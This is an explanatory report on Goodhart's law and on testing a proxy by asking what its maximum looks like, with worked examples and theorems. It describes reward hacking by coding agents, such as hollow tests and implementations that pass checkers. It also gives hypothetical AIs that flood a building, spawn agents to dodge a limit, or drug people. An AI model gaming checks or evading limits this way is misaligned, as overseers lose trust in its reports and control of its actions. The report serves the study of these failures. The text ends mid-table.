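# Testing a proxy by asking what its maximum looks like

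## Proxies, goals and what the test asks

A proxy is a measure that people use in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Height is a fair proxy for basketball ability. *Relative Age Effects in Basketball* gives the average height as 5 ft 9 in for American men and 6 ft 6 in for players in the NBA, the top American professional league. A taller player's shots have less far to travel to the basket, and he can reach higher to block opponents' shots. In a 2013 WBUR radio interview, *Can ZIP Codes Predict NBA Success?*, the writer Seth Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that each extra inch nearly doubles a man's chance of reaching the NBA, at almost every height.

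The same rule gives an absurd answer for the tallest man on record. Robert Wadlow stood 8 ft 11 in (2.72 m) in 1940, 29 inches above the NBA average. Doubling the likelihood for each inch would make him some 500 million times as likely to play in the league as a man of 6 ft 6 in. Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow* reports that he walked with leg braces and a stick because of the pituitary disorder that had made him so tall, and that he had so little feeling in his extremities that he did not notice a brace rubbing his skin. He died at 22 of the infected wound. The rule may be right about the men it came from, who were tall through ordinary inheritance and good nutrition, but Wadlow's height came from a disease.

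### Goal, proxy and error

The goal is what the designer wants, and V is its value for a given outcome. The proxy is the measure that someone optimizes in place of the goal, and U is its score. The error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. This equation assumes that U and V share a scale, as they do when U is an estimate of V. Height in inches and basketball skill don't share a scale, but one can still compare ranks by asking how skilled the tallest one per cent of people are compared with the most skilled one per cent.

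In machine learning, developers usually optimize a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's message and the action is the reply. Developers often cannot write down what a good reply is, so they ask people which replies they prefer and use the answers to train a second model, the reward model, to score new replies. The reward model is the proxy, and what people really want from the chatbot is the goal.

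*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a measure as a proxy if it correlates positively with the goal across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. The base policy is some ordinary way of behaving before any optimization. This definition excludes the exact opposite of the goal, which would harm the goal if optimized but which nobody would call a failed proxy.

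One case from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The goal is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. While the autonomous cars drive much as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized the policy for speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely and average speed rose, but the drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. The result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving on the commute-time measure that stood for the goal.

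### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general warning goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. A later and better known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens. Scott Garrabrant proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that at least four different mechanisms underlie the law, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked them out in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*.

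Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy U is the sum of the goal V and noise X, picking the outcome with the highest U selects for high X as well as high V, so V will predictably be lower than the score suggests. For example, if V and X are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an outcome that scores 4 points above average on U will, on average, be 2 points above average on V, and the other 2 points will be noise.

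Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal, or when intervening changes the relation between the two. In Garrabrant's example, a person notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different aims and a reason to raise the proxy, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

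The Wadlow case is an example of extremal Goodhart. Outcomes with extreme proxy scores may differ from the ordinary outcomes in which people saw the proxy and the goal agree.

The regressional and extremal kinds are easy to confuse. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind is hardly Goodhart's law, because the proxy has not become a worse guide at the top. A random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best man of 6 ft 3 in, but seven-footers are still better on average than men of that height. *Body Height of Elite Basketball Players*, a study of World Cup teams, finds something like this among professionals. The taller of two equally skilled guards tends to perform better, while among centres, whom teams already choose for height, the difference comes from knowledge and skill. Garrabrant's advice fits the objection. If noise is the only problem,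 Garrabrant advises still taking the option with the highest score, but expecting it to be less good than its score suggests.

*The reverse Goodhart problem* distinguishes two ways a proxy U can fall short of a goal V. Maximizing U will almost certainly raise V less than maximizing V would, which is a tautology. But V's rise doesn't have to slow and then reverse as someone pushes U ever higher, and for some pairs of proxy and goal it never does. A test should look for that downturn, because practically every proxy would fail a test that required the best possible V.

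*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies Garrabrant's four kinds to AI agents that write software, but defines some of them differently. It defines the extremal kind by its symptom, which is that more optimization past some threshold makes the true result worse. For example, an agent told to maximize test coverage writes tests that run every line of code but check none of the logic. The paper also classes as extremal 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations, meaning code that passes the checker without doing the job. In its "regressional" kind, the correlation between proxy and goal weakens under optimization pressure, which would often count as extremal under Garrabrant's definitions.

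### Two ways the extremes go wrong

Model insufficiency is one of two routes to extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. It occurs when people model the relation between proxy and goal too simply because they learned it from a limited range of cases. The true relation may be the same everywhere, but its more complicated parts are too small to notice within that range.

Garrabrant's example of sugar follows this pattern. A taste for sweetness served human ancestors well when sugar was scarce, but serves their descendants badly now that sugar is plentiful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefit of eating s units of sugar is s − 0.01s² and the proxy is s. Up to 5 units, the two differ by at most 0.25, which few observers would notice. The benefit peaks at 50 units and falls back to zero at 100, while the proxy keeps rising.

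The other route is a change in regime, where people may have learned the relation correctly for the range they observed, but a different relation holds beyond some threshold. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest formula, V equals U plus one constant up to the threshold, and U plus a different constant above it. A higher score is still better on either side of the threshold, and all the harm comes from the step between them, but real cases can be much worse.

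Both of their examples of a change in regime concern wind. An instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Up to that limit its readings are a sound guide to wind damage, and at the limit and beyond, the same readings go with more damage than the earlier records would lead anyone to expect. Nothing about the wind has changed, only the measurement. In the other example the physics changes. Wind speed varies with height in one way inside the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air nearest the ground, and in another way above it, so that a correct rule for low altitudes fails higher up. (They have a third wind example for the causal kind: build enough windmills where a model predicts strong wind, and the windmills alter the wind.)

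The two routes differ in what could have prevented the failure. Better modelling of the ordinary data might have revealed the small curved term in the sugar formula. Careful work on readings from near the ground would not reveal what happens above the boundary layer unless the modeller also knew some meteorology.

### Why a high correlation says little about the extreme

A proxy can correlate strongly with its goal and still fail at the extremes, because a correlation is a kind of average over all the cases and extreme cases are few. In a million people whose height and skill are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the ten tallest would stand about 4.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the mean, and their skill would typically be about 3.6 above it. If those ten instead had skill 5 standard deviations below average, the correlation would drop only from 0.8000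 to about 0.7996. No one would notice the change, but anyone who picked players by taking the tallest would get a hopeless one every time.

Limits on what is possible can undo a correlation even when nobody has planted bad cases. Garrabrant imagines U and V as two correlated normal variables, but allows only points within a large circle around the average. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the highest U. At first, drawing more points leads to higher values of both U and V. With enough draws, the chosen point is near the edge of the circle, close to where U is highest and V is exactly average. The strength of the correlation no longer matters at that stage, because the shape of the boundary determines which point has the highest U.

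Statisticians who work on financial risk measure how variables relate at their extremes with the coefficient of tail dependence. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) defines it as the probability that one variable is extremely high given that the other is, in the limit as the threshold for "extremely high" rises. For two normal variables, it is zero at any correlation below 1. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* accordingly treats the correlation coefficient as adequate only for normal-like (elliptical) distributions and for events of moderate size. For two positively correlated normal variables, a tail dependence of zero means that the very highest scorers on U are seldom also the very best on V, which is regressional Goodhart again. It does not mean that they are bad, because the average V keeps rising with U.

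There are now proofs of how bad proxies can be. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives the goal to its lowest possible value, whatever the method of optimization. They show that in a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect by human standards, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one state. Their example is a railway junction with two trains. People value the state in which both go straight at 0.9, the two states in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state in which both turn and crash at 0. The proxy matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash a 1. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of switches, so the one wrong state becomes a vanishingly small share of the total.

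The result is starker in a continuous world. Some catastrophic proxy will pass a check however little disagreement with the true goal the check allows, and however rarely it allows more. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the true goal at its worst point. Cross and colleagues concede that such a proxy is not very natural and that they have shown only that it exists. Their model does not specify which proxies training tends to produce, so it cannot show how likely a catastrophic one is. The proofs are therefore no reason to expect every proxy to be catastrophic, but they do mean that no level of average agreement, however high, can replace examining the proxy's maximum.

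### The maximum test

The maximum test, as this report calls it, is to ask what the outcomes with the highest possible proxy score would look like and whether they would serve the goal.

One form of the test is a thought experiment in which someone imagines the proxy's maximum and judges it. They often look for what writers on alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) call edge instantiation, the tendency of a maximum to lie at an extreme that nobody meant. This takes a minute when the proxy is height, because a person who asks how a man could grow to nearly nine feet tall will think of illness before basketball.

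The other form of the test is an experiment in which someone optimizes a system towards the proxy's maximum and measures the goal separately along the way, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with simulated traffic. When the goal is human preference, which is expensive to measure, experimenters can use a large fixed reward model in its place.

Neither form requires anyone to know beforehand where the proxy will start to fail, which is an advantage because that threshold is usually unknown. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate it in advance for general-purpose AI systems, because nobody has a mathematical description of the gap between what developers intend and what their systems learn. The paper concludes that there should be a limit on how hard developers optimize such systems. It also follows, more modestly, that the proxy's maximum is a sensible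 place to look when the threshold is unknown.

The heuristic has no single founding text. One strand comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, who coined the term "Goodhart's curse" in the Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* for the way that optimizing a proxy U "seeks out upward divergence" of U from the goal V. Garrabrant took up the idea in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which listed edge instantiation, overfitting and the winner's curse among its relatives, and he later replaced that essay with his taxonomy. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, so that pursuing a slightly altered version of it to the end would lead somewhere worthless. Cross and colleagues set out to model that argument. The experiments with reward models come from machine learning, and Laidlaw and colleagues draw on both those experiments and the taxonomy.

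## Imagining the highest-scoring outcome

A designer can run the maximum test as a thought experiment before building anything. It takes six steps:

1. Write the proxy U as a function of outcomes, that is, a rule that gives every possible state of affairs a score.
2. Forget the outcomes that inspired it. They are now a few candidates among many.
3. Ask which possible outcome scores highest, leaving aside for the moment whether any real system could bring it about.
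4. List what U does not mention, such as size, cost or side effects, and let each item go to whatever extreme raises the score.
5. Judge the result by the goal V.
6. If the result is bad, patch U to exclude it and go back to step 3.

The second step is harder than it sounds. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that some people stop once they have shown that a good outcome raises U. Making people happy does produce smiles, but that doesn't mean an AI built to produce smiles would make people happy. Something else might produce more smiles, so somebody has to look for alternatives.

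### Smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that future machines should love people. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into much more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that led to it.

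In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky examined the part of Hibbard's proposal about faces. Hibbard was thinking of happy people, but if U is the number of smiling faces that the recognizer counts, a face can be any size, be made of any material and have nobody behind it. Halving a face's height, width and depth leaves enough material for eight faces, so making each face as small as possible gives the most faces. Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

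Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, quoted the question and called its assumptions contradictory. The AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. Even simple neural networks, he argued, could learn to tell them apart.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two pictures apart is easy but doesn't settle which of them the learned rule counts as a smile. If the training photographs show only ordinary faces, a rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits them as well as a rule that doesn't. The rule people use is not obvious either, since many would say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling although she is only paint. Greater intelligence would make the AI better at finding high scores without changing what scores high. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email to Hibbard, wrote that AI researchers, once including himself, tend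 to judge how stupid an AI is by how far its choices are from what they want.

Hibbard objected later in the exchange that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem" and was relying on examples that "fail trivially". He had a point about this particular maximum, because a designer who has thought of molecular smileys can add pictures of them to the training set and label them as not smiling. But even if the recognizer classifies every face it will ever see as Hibbard would, the AI could still tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and make copies, which was Yudkowsky's next example. Hibbard had also revised his proposal in 2004 so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. For that version, Yudkowsky imagined a horde of easily made objects resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

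The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it as an AI doing what people ask, when the request turns out to be "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways". In Bostrom's example, which John Danaher retells for the technology think tank IEET, an AI told to make people smile paralyses everyone's facial muscles into broad smiles because that is easier than thinking up jokes. Bostrom argues that forbidding direct interference with the muscles would not solve the problem. The reading group's guide mentions that the AI could alter people's neurochemicals instead.

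### Compression

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that data becomes interesting to an observer who is learning to compress it better. Compressing data means finding a shorter description of it, as a physicist does by replacing a table of measurements with one equation. At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed that the best and most moral thing for an AI to maximize was the gain in compression over time, because this would lead the AI to do science and make art.

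Maximizing the gain in compression, rather than compression itself, rules out one bad maximum. An AI that maximized compression could just look at a blank wall, because a picture of a blank wall compresses very well. But the gain would be zero, because the picture never compresses any better than it did at first.

Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested a different maximum. The AI could build a device that encrypts a long, regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the result and then reveals the key. If the stream is a million zeros, the AI at first needs about a million bits to store the encrypted version, because it looks like random noise and has no shorter description. Once the AI has the key, it can store just the key, the decryption method and the words "a million zeros", which might take a few thousand bits. This saves more than 99 per cent of the bits,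 and the device can start again at once with a new key. The AI learns nothing and makes no art in this outcome, but U does not depend on where the data comes from or whether the AI learns anything about the world.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* uses this case to illustrate a general schema, in which E[U | π] is the expected proxy score if the AI follows a policy π.

The designer considers a set of policies, Π_N, and finds that π₁ has the highest expected score of them all. Here π₁ is "do art and science". The designer also judges that π₁ would be good, so that E[V | π₁] > E[V], and concludes that an AI maximizing U would be a good thing to build. But the AI searches a different set, Π_M. This set contains π₁, and it also contains a policy π₀ that the designer never considered, with

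E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁].

Here π₀ is "encrypt streams and reveal the keys", and the AI will choose it over π₁. Failing to foresee π₀ would not matter if it were as good as π₁ as measured by V. An unforeseen maximum is a problem when π₀ produces much less V than π₁, or does outright harm.

The designer's mistake is to treat the best policy in Π_N as the best policy in Π_M. The designer may still be right that art and science (π₁) produce large gains in compression and are the best of the policies in Π_N.

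### A cauldron and its patches

The first two cases involve a machine of superhuman power, but the same thing can happen with a simple task. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* adapts the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone wants an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and gives it a U that rises with the amount of water in contact with the inside of the cauldron. Water that spills over the rim and across the floor still counts if it is continuous with the water inside. Since U includes no penalty for water on the floor, four thousand buckets score higher than four, and the AI floods the building.

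The designer's first patch is a rule that the AI may move no more than 50 kilograms of material in total. This looks sensible, because four ten-litre buckets hold 40 kilograms of water. But the AI uses its 50 kilograms to build other agents, which build more agents, and together they flood the building. The patch limits what the AI itself moves and does not mention what anything else moves on its behalf. (Giving full marks for four buckets and nothing extra for more is not an obvious cure either, since the AI could still keep pouring to be surer that the cauldron stays full.)

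When a designer forbids the highest-scoring option, the next highest is often the most similar option that the rule fails to cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named after this pattern. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the forbidden behaviour probably had a high score before it was forbidden. Very similar behaviours are likely to share whatever earned that score.

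Arbital's example is an AI with the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and once they have penalized every prohibited drug, it starts to research a new one. They forbid it to force psychoactive drugs on anyone, so it plans to build a separate machine that will. They forbid that, and it plans to pay people to do it, and later to advertise heroin to willing customers. After one more patch, the AI goes back to helping landladies with the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, it is too capable for the programmers to edit.

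The sixth step is to look for a new maximum after every patch, because a designer who patched U once and saw the AI return to its chores could easily conclude that U had passed the test. If each round produces a bad outcome similar to the last, U probably lacks something too large for a list of exceptions to supply.

Patching works where people can list every option. In noughts and crosses, a rule against playing in the centre covers everything it is meant to forbid, because there are only nine squares. Patching fails in what Arbital calls rich domains. The word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules, which a short list of forbidden substances will not capture. Businesses exploit the same kind of gap when a government bans a profitable practice and they move to the closest legal alternative.

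One commenter on the Arbital article agreed with the argument but doubted that it describes a danger. The commenter wrote that nobody sensible would build an AI to maximize a formula with a few penalties attached, because such a design "looks totally doomed". On this view, the happiness story is a reason to reject explicitly defined goals but is little evidence about systems designed in other ways. The reply was that the problem needs only a system that takes the maximum of something over a rich set of options, and that less obviously doomed designs may do that at some stage. The maximum test doesn't depend much on who is right, since it applies wherever someone optimizes a proxy hard and there is less reason to run it elsewhere.

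### An extreme solution or a broken relation

Molecular smileys, revealed keys and flooded rooms are all examples of edge instantiation. Yudkowsky defines this as the tendency of most objectives that people might write down or teach to reach their maximum at an edge of the possible solutions that seems weird to people. He distinguishes it from mere ambiguity, which might lead an AI to pick any meaning of "smile" at random, often a reasonable one. A maximizer picks the meaning that allows the highest score, which is usually an odd one. This problem wouldn't arise if people could write down everything they value, because the highest-scoring outcome would then be the one they most wanted, however extreme it was.

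Yudkowsky treats edge instantiation as a special case of unforeseen maximum, which he treats in turn as a special case of perverse instantiation. Whether a maximum is unforeseen depends on who is considering it. Hibbard did not foresee molecular smileys in 2001. They would not surprise anyone who has read his argument with Yudkowsky, but they are still just as far from an ordinary smile.

Edge instantiation often occurs together with extremal Goodhart, but edge instantiation concerns where the maximum lies, while extremal Goodhart is the claim that an observed relation between proxy and goal fails there. The smile case has both, because smiles go with happiness in daily life but not at the maximum, which is also bizarre.

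Edge instantiation can occur without an observed relation breaking down. Suppose a man tells a shopping program to find the cheapest chair on the internet, and it orders him a chair for a doll's house, because price was the only thing he specified and the cheapest chair was one of the smallest. Suppose also that, among ordinary chairs, cheap ones had never been better value than expensive ones. Then there was no observed relation between price and value to break down.

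The taste for sugar, with its invented benefit that falls back to zero at 100 units, can serve as an example of extremal Goodhart alone. If 100 units are available, the sweetest possible outcome is to eat them all and gain nothing. Sweetness no longer tracks benefit as it did for small amounts, but the outcome is still what one would picture on hearing "eat sweet things", only in a larger quantity.

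The sugar case shows a weakness in the thought experiment. A person looking for something grotesque at the maximum will find an emptied larder and may see nothing wrong. To notice the problem, they would have to know what that much sugar does to people, and imagining the scene more vividly won't teach them that.

### Why imagination misses bad maxima

Failing to imagine a bad maximum is only weak evidence that a proxy is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of proxies of a certain kind have a bad maximum, and that a careful person spots 30 per cent of these. If this person finds nothing, the chance of a bad maximum falls only from 80 to about 74 per cent. If the person would spot 95 per cent of them, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 17 per cent. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search is, and there are several reasons to think that people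 search badly.

A strong optimizer can consider more options than a person can. Yudkowsky calls it "exceptionally untrustworthy" to try to picture every strategy of an advanced AI in order to confirm that the maximum is safe. Watching the system while it is weak doesn't solve this problem, because it has fewer options then. In *Magical Categories* he notes that an AI built to produce smiles would seem to work correctly as long as it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers.

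People also tend to think of options that are both common and good. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) told participants about an invented hobby called flubbing. They showed each participant how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in the past week, with a health grade for every amount. Some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was dangerous, though the amounts came from the same distributions. When asked for the first number of minutes that came to mind, participants answered 60 on average if they had learned that flubbing was healthy and 34 if they had learned that it was dangerous.

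The model that best fitted these answers multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was. A model that added the two fitted less well. This is a problem for the maximum test, because a product is small if either factor is small and even smaller if both are. An option rated 0.9 on each gets 0.81, while one rated 0.1 on each gets 0.01. A galaxy full of molecular smileys has never happened and would be terrible, so it rates low on both and is unlikely to come to mind first. However, the experiment measured first thoughts, and people running the maximum test can take as long as they like.

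Having time to think seems to help. Phillips (2017) describes a study in which participants judged what was possible in various situations. In one, a man's car breaks down on the way to the airport, and participants judged whether he could hail a taxi, sneak onto public transport or teleport. Those who had to answer within a second and a half called immoral acts, such as sneaking onto public transport, impossible more often than those who could deliberate.

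Even with time to think, people can miss an option because it was a bad one in the past. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) had people play a game with trains and cargo. In some problems, the best solution was to sacrifice a low-value piece of cargo to save a high-value one. When players could do this by flipping a switch to divert the train, they found the best solution 94.5 per cent of the time. When they had to push the low-value cargo in front of the train, a move that had been pointless in practice rounds, they found it only 62.5 per cent of the time, even though the game made them wait seven seconds before moving. In a second experiment, players who had seven seconds to finish the round found this solution 36.9 per cent of the time.

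Players had no moral reason to avoid pushing a box, and they had only 3,125 possible sequences to search, since each round allowed five moves with five choices for each. Zhang and colleagues attribute the players' poor results to the low value they had learned to give such pushes. A machine planner that used learned values to guide its search had the same weakness. The evidence about practice is mixed, though, because in a third experiment players with no practice rounds did about as badly on these problems as players who had them. After players had solved one pushing problem, they were about 13 per cent more likely to solve the next ones, which suggests that working through known bad maxima may make it easier to think of new ones.

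*Missing the weird alternative* offers a similar explanation for why designers overlook bad maxima, but raises the objection that if people could search only for options they liked, no chess player could find an opponent's best move. It answers that taking another's point of view may need deliberate effort, which people may not make for an AI they feel warmly about. They may also find it easier to imagine an opponent who wants them to lose than an AI that wants as many smiles as possible, since their ancestors never met anyone who wanted that.

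Designers may also have a motive not to ask what a proxy's maximum looks like. In his 2001 article, Hibbard warned against maximizing average human happiness, because a machine might then learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He applied the maximum test correctly there, but the same article contains the proposal that Yudkowsky attacked. Arbital suggests that people who have found a convenient way to serve a goal start to argue for it and treat any higher-scoring alternative as an enemy. Others take criticism of the proxy as criticism of the thing it measures, although someone can think a universe of nothing but apple pie would be worth little without finding anything wrong with apple pie.

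A better method of search can make up for some of this. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* describes the error of ruling out every possibility one can think of and concluding that there are no others, which it calls "exhaustive free association". One reader of the essay, discussing whether AI could kill everyone, argued that forecasters who list known disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, will miss any disaster that has not happened yet. The reader proposed listing what people need to live, such as farmland and breathable air, and asking whether an AI could take each one away.

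The same change improves the fourth step of the thought experiment. The designer can list what a happy life depends on and ask, for each item, whether U would fall if it disappeared, instead of trying to think of strange ways to produce smiles. If the people disappeared and the smiling faces stayed, the count of smiles would not fall, which exposes the flaw.

Finding a bad maximum is much stronger evidence than failing to find one, since a single π₀ is enough to show that U can reward the wrong thing. The finder still has to show that the outcome is possible, that it would be bad, and that U scores it higher than the outcome the designer wanted. For the cauldron, anyone can check the scores by comparing 4,000 with 4. Hibbard and Yudkowsky could not settle their argument about molecular smileys this way, because the score would have come from a recognizer that nobody had built. When a recognizer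 exists, someone can show it a picture of a molecular smiley and read the score.

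## Why the highest-scoring outcome is often strange

An AI that maximizes the number of smiling faces would make them tiny, because the same amount of material makes more faces if each one is smaller. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The result may be terrible if people care about one of those variables. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximizes human safety and drives human freedom to zero.

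The usual cause is competition for resources. Time, money or materials used for things U ignores could be used for things U counts. Moving them would raise the score, so at the maximum none are left to move. Russell was right to write "often", because some variables don't compete for resources with the things U counts. An AI that floods a building to fill a cauldron gains nothing by repainting the walls, so they may well stay the same colour.

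### Twelve hours to divide

Suppose an app plans how a student divides twelve hours a day among study (a hours), piano practice (b) and friends (c). Let the true value of a plan be V = ln a + ln b + ln c. Doubling the time for any activity adds the same amount to V, so going from one hour to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The app's designer forgot about friends, so the app scores plans by U = ln a + ln b.

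| Study | Piano | Friends | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |

The student starts with six hours for friends. Cutting this to four raises both U and V, so someone who checked the app at this stage would conclude that U was a good proxy. But V is highest at four hours, when all three activities get equal time. With further cuts, the time taken from friends is worth more than the time added to study and piano, and once friends get less than about 2.3 hours, the student is worse off than at the start.

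The final gains in U are the smallest and reduce V the most. In the last plan, the student sees friends for 12 minutes a day. Giving up those minutes too would raise U only from 3.55 to its maximum of 3.58, but as c approached zero, ln c would fall without limit, and so would V.

The designer could have prevented this by including time with friends in U, even with a badly wrong weight. If U gave ln c half its proper weight, the highest-scoring plan would leave 2.4 hours for friends and V would be 4.01, slightly better than at the start. With a tenth of the proper weight, friends would get 34 minutes and V would be 2.93, which is poor but far from an unlimited loss.

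### When an omission does unlimited harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of a proxy is bound to end badly. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- V rises with every attribute, and U rises with every attribute it covers.
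- Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so nobody can raise them all for ever.
- Each attribute has a floor, a value below which it cannot go.
- The robot changes the world gradually and ends up as close as one likes to the highest possible U, or raises U without limit if there is no highest value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that U omits ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that U covers, which would increase U, so the state would not be final. This is Russell's observation without the "often", which they can drop because they assume that all attributes compete for the same resource.

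Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be high. Their main theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring V down to any chosen level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor for that level. The second is that the possible outcomes with at least a given V always form a compact set, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad.

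In the student's app, the floor determines whether the proxy passes the maximum test. If the student's parents insist on at least three hours a day with friends, the plan with the highest U is 4.5 hours each for study and piano and three for friends. V is then 4.11, which is better than at the start, so the proxy passes. If they insist on only two hours, the highest-scoring plan gives a V of 3.91, which is worse than at the start, so the proxy fails.

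Compactness fails if trading one thing for another never becomes a net loss. If every hour were worth the same however the student spent it, moving time from friends to study would never leave the student worse off, however often the app did it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds more naturally when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources to get.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose, using invented values, that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the designers optimize revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5. If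 they continue until diversity and well-being fall to zero, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the site eventually ended up worse than it began, whichever two attributes the designers chose to optimize.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer thought the theorem proved less than it seemed to. The reviewer paraphrased it as saying that going arbitrarily far does unlimited harm unless one can go arbitrarily far without unlimited harm. The reviewer also wrote that the result depends heavily on the assumptions about everything strictly increasing. Both criticisms are fair. The theorem is most useful as a list of the assumptions someone has to accept before expecting the worst from an incomplete proxy. It does not cover a proxy that stops rewarding an attribute above some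 amount, or one that includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to escape the result. In one, the robot can leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so any gain in U can be a gain in V. However, another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the world changes by itself. If nobody mentioned the height of a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting it back.

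The other escape is for the person to keep changing the proxy. At each step, they choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add most to V per unit of the resource. For the student, the sensitivities are 1/a, 1/b and 1/c. These start at 1/3 for study, 1/3 for piano and 1/6 for friends, so leaving friends out of the proxy is right at first. When each activity has four hours, all three sensitivities are 1/4 and the student should stop the app. If it continued until friends had only two hours, their sensitivity would be 1/2, against 1/5 for the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method keeps improving V until the most sensitive attributes are about equal in sensitivity, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts.

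The same reviewer objected that nobody can calculate the sensitivities without knowing V, and anyone who knew V could give it to the robot. In practice, a student may notice that they are lonely without being able to write a formula for a good life. But the proof assumes exact sensitivities, so it cannot show how well such rough impressions would work.

### Ordinary targets

Russell's observation is easiest to believe when the objective is to maximise some quantity. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers whether it still holds when the objective is to produce an ordinary amount. Suppose a factory's AI should make 15 widgets, and U = −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. The AI has no reason to make a million widgets, so it might seem to have no reason to take extreme measures either.

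But the number of widgets also depends on luck, such as late deliveries and broken machines. Averaged over this luck, the score is

E[U] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

The AI can bring the last term to zero by running the factory normally, which leaves only the variance to improve. If an ordinary factory makes 15 widgets on average with a standard deviation of 2, its expected score is −4. A factory with spare machines, its own suppliers and nobody able to interrupt it might get the standard deviation down to 0.1 and the expected score up to −0.01. Hitting an ordinary target with near certainty can require an unusual factory, so anyone who applies the maximum test to a modest target should ask what it would take to be almost sure of reaching it.

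### A limit on what is possible

The designer of the student's app forgot something, but a proxy's maximum can also disappoint because of limits on what is possible. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of two correlated normal variables inside a circle. Let the proxy U and the goal V each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and let the circle have radius 5, so that U² + V² is at most 25. Without the circle, the expected V would be 0.8 times U at every score.

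| U | Expected V without the circle | Expected V with the circle | Share of draws that score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.39 | about 1 in 800 |
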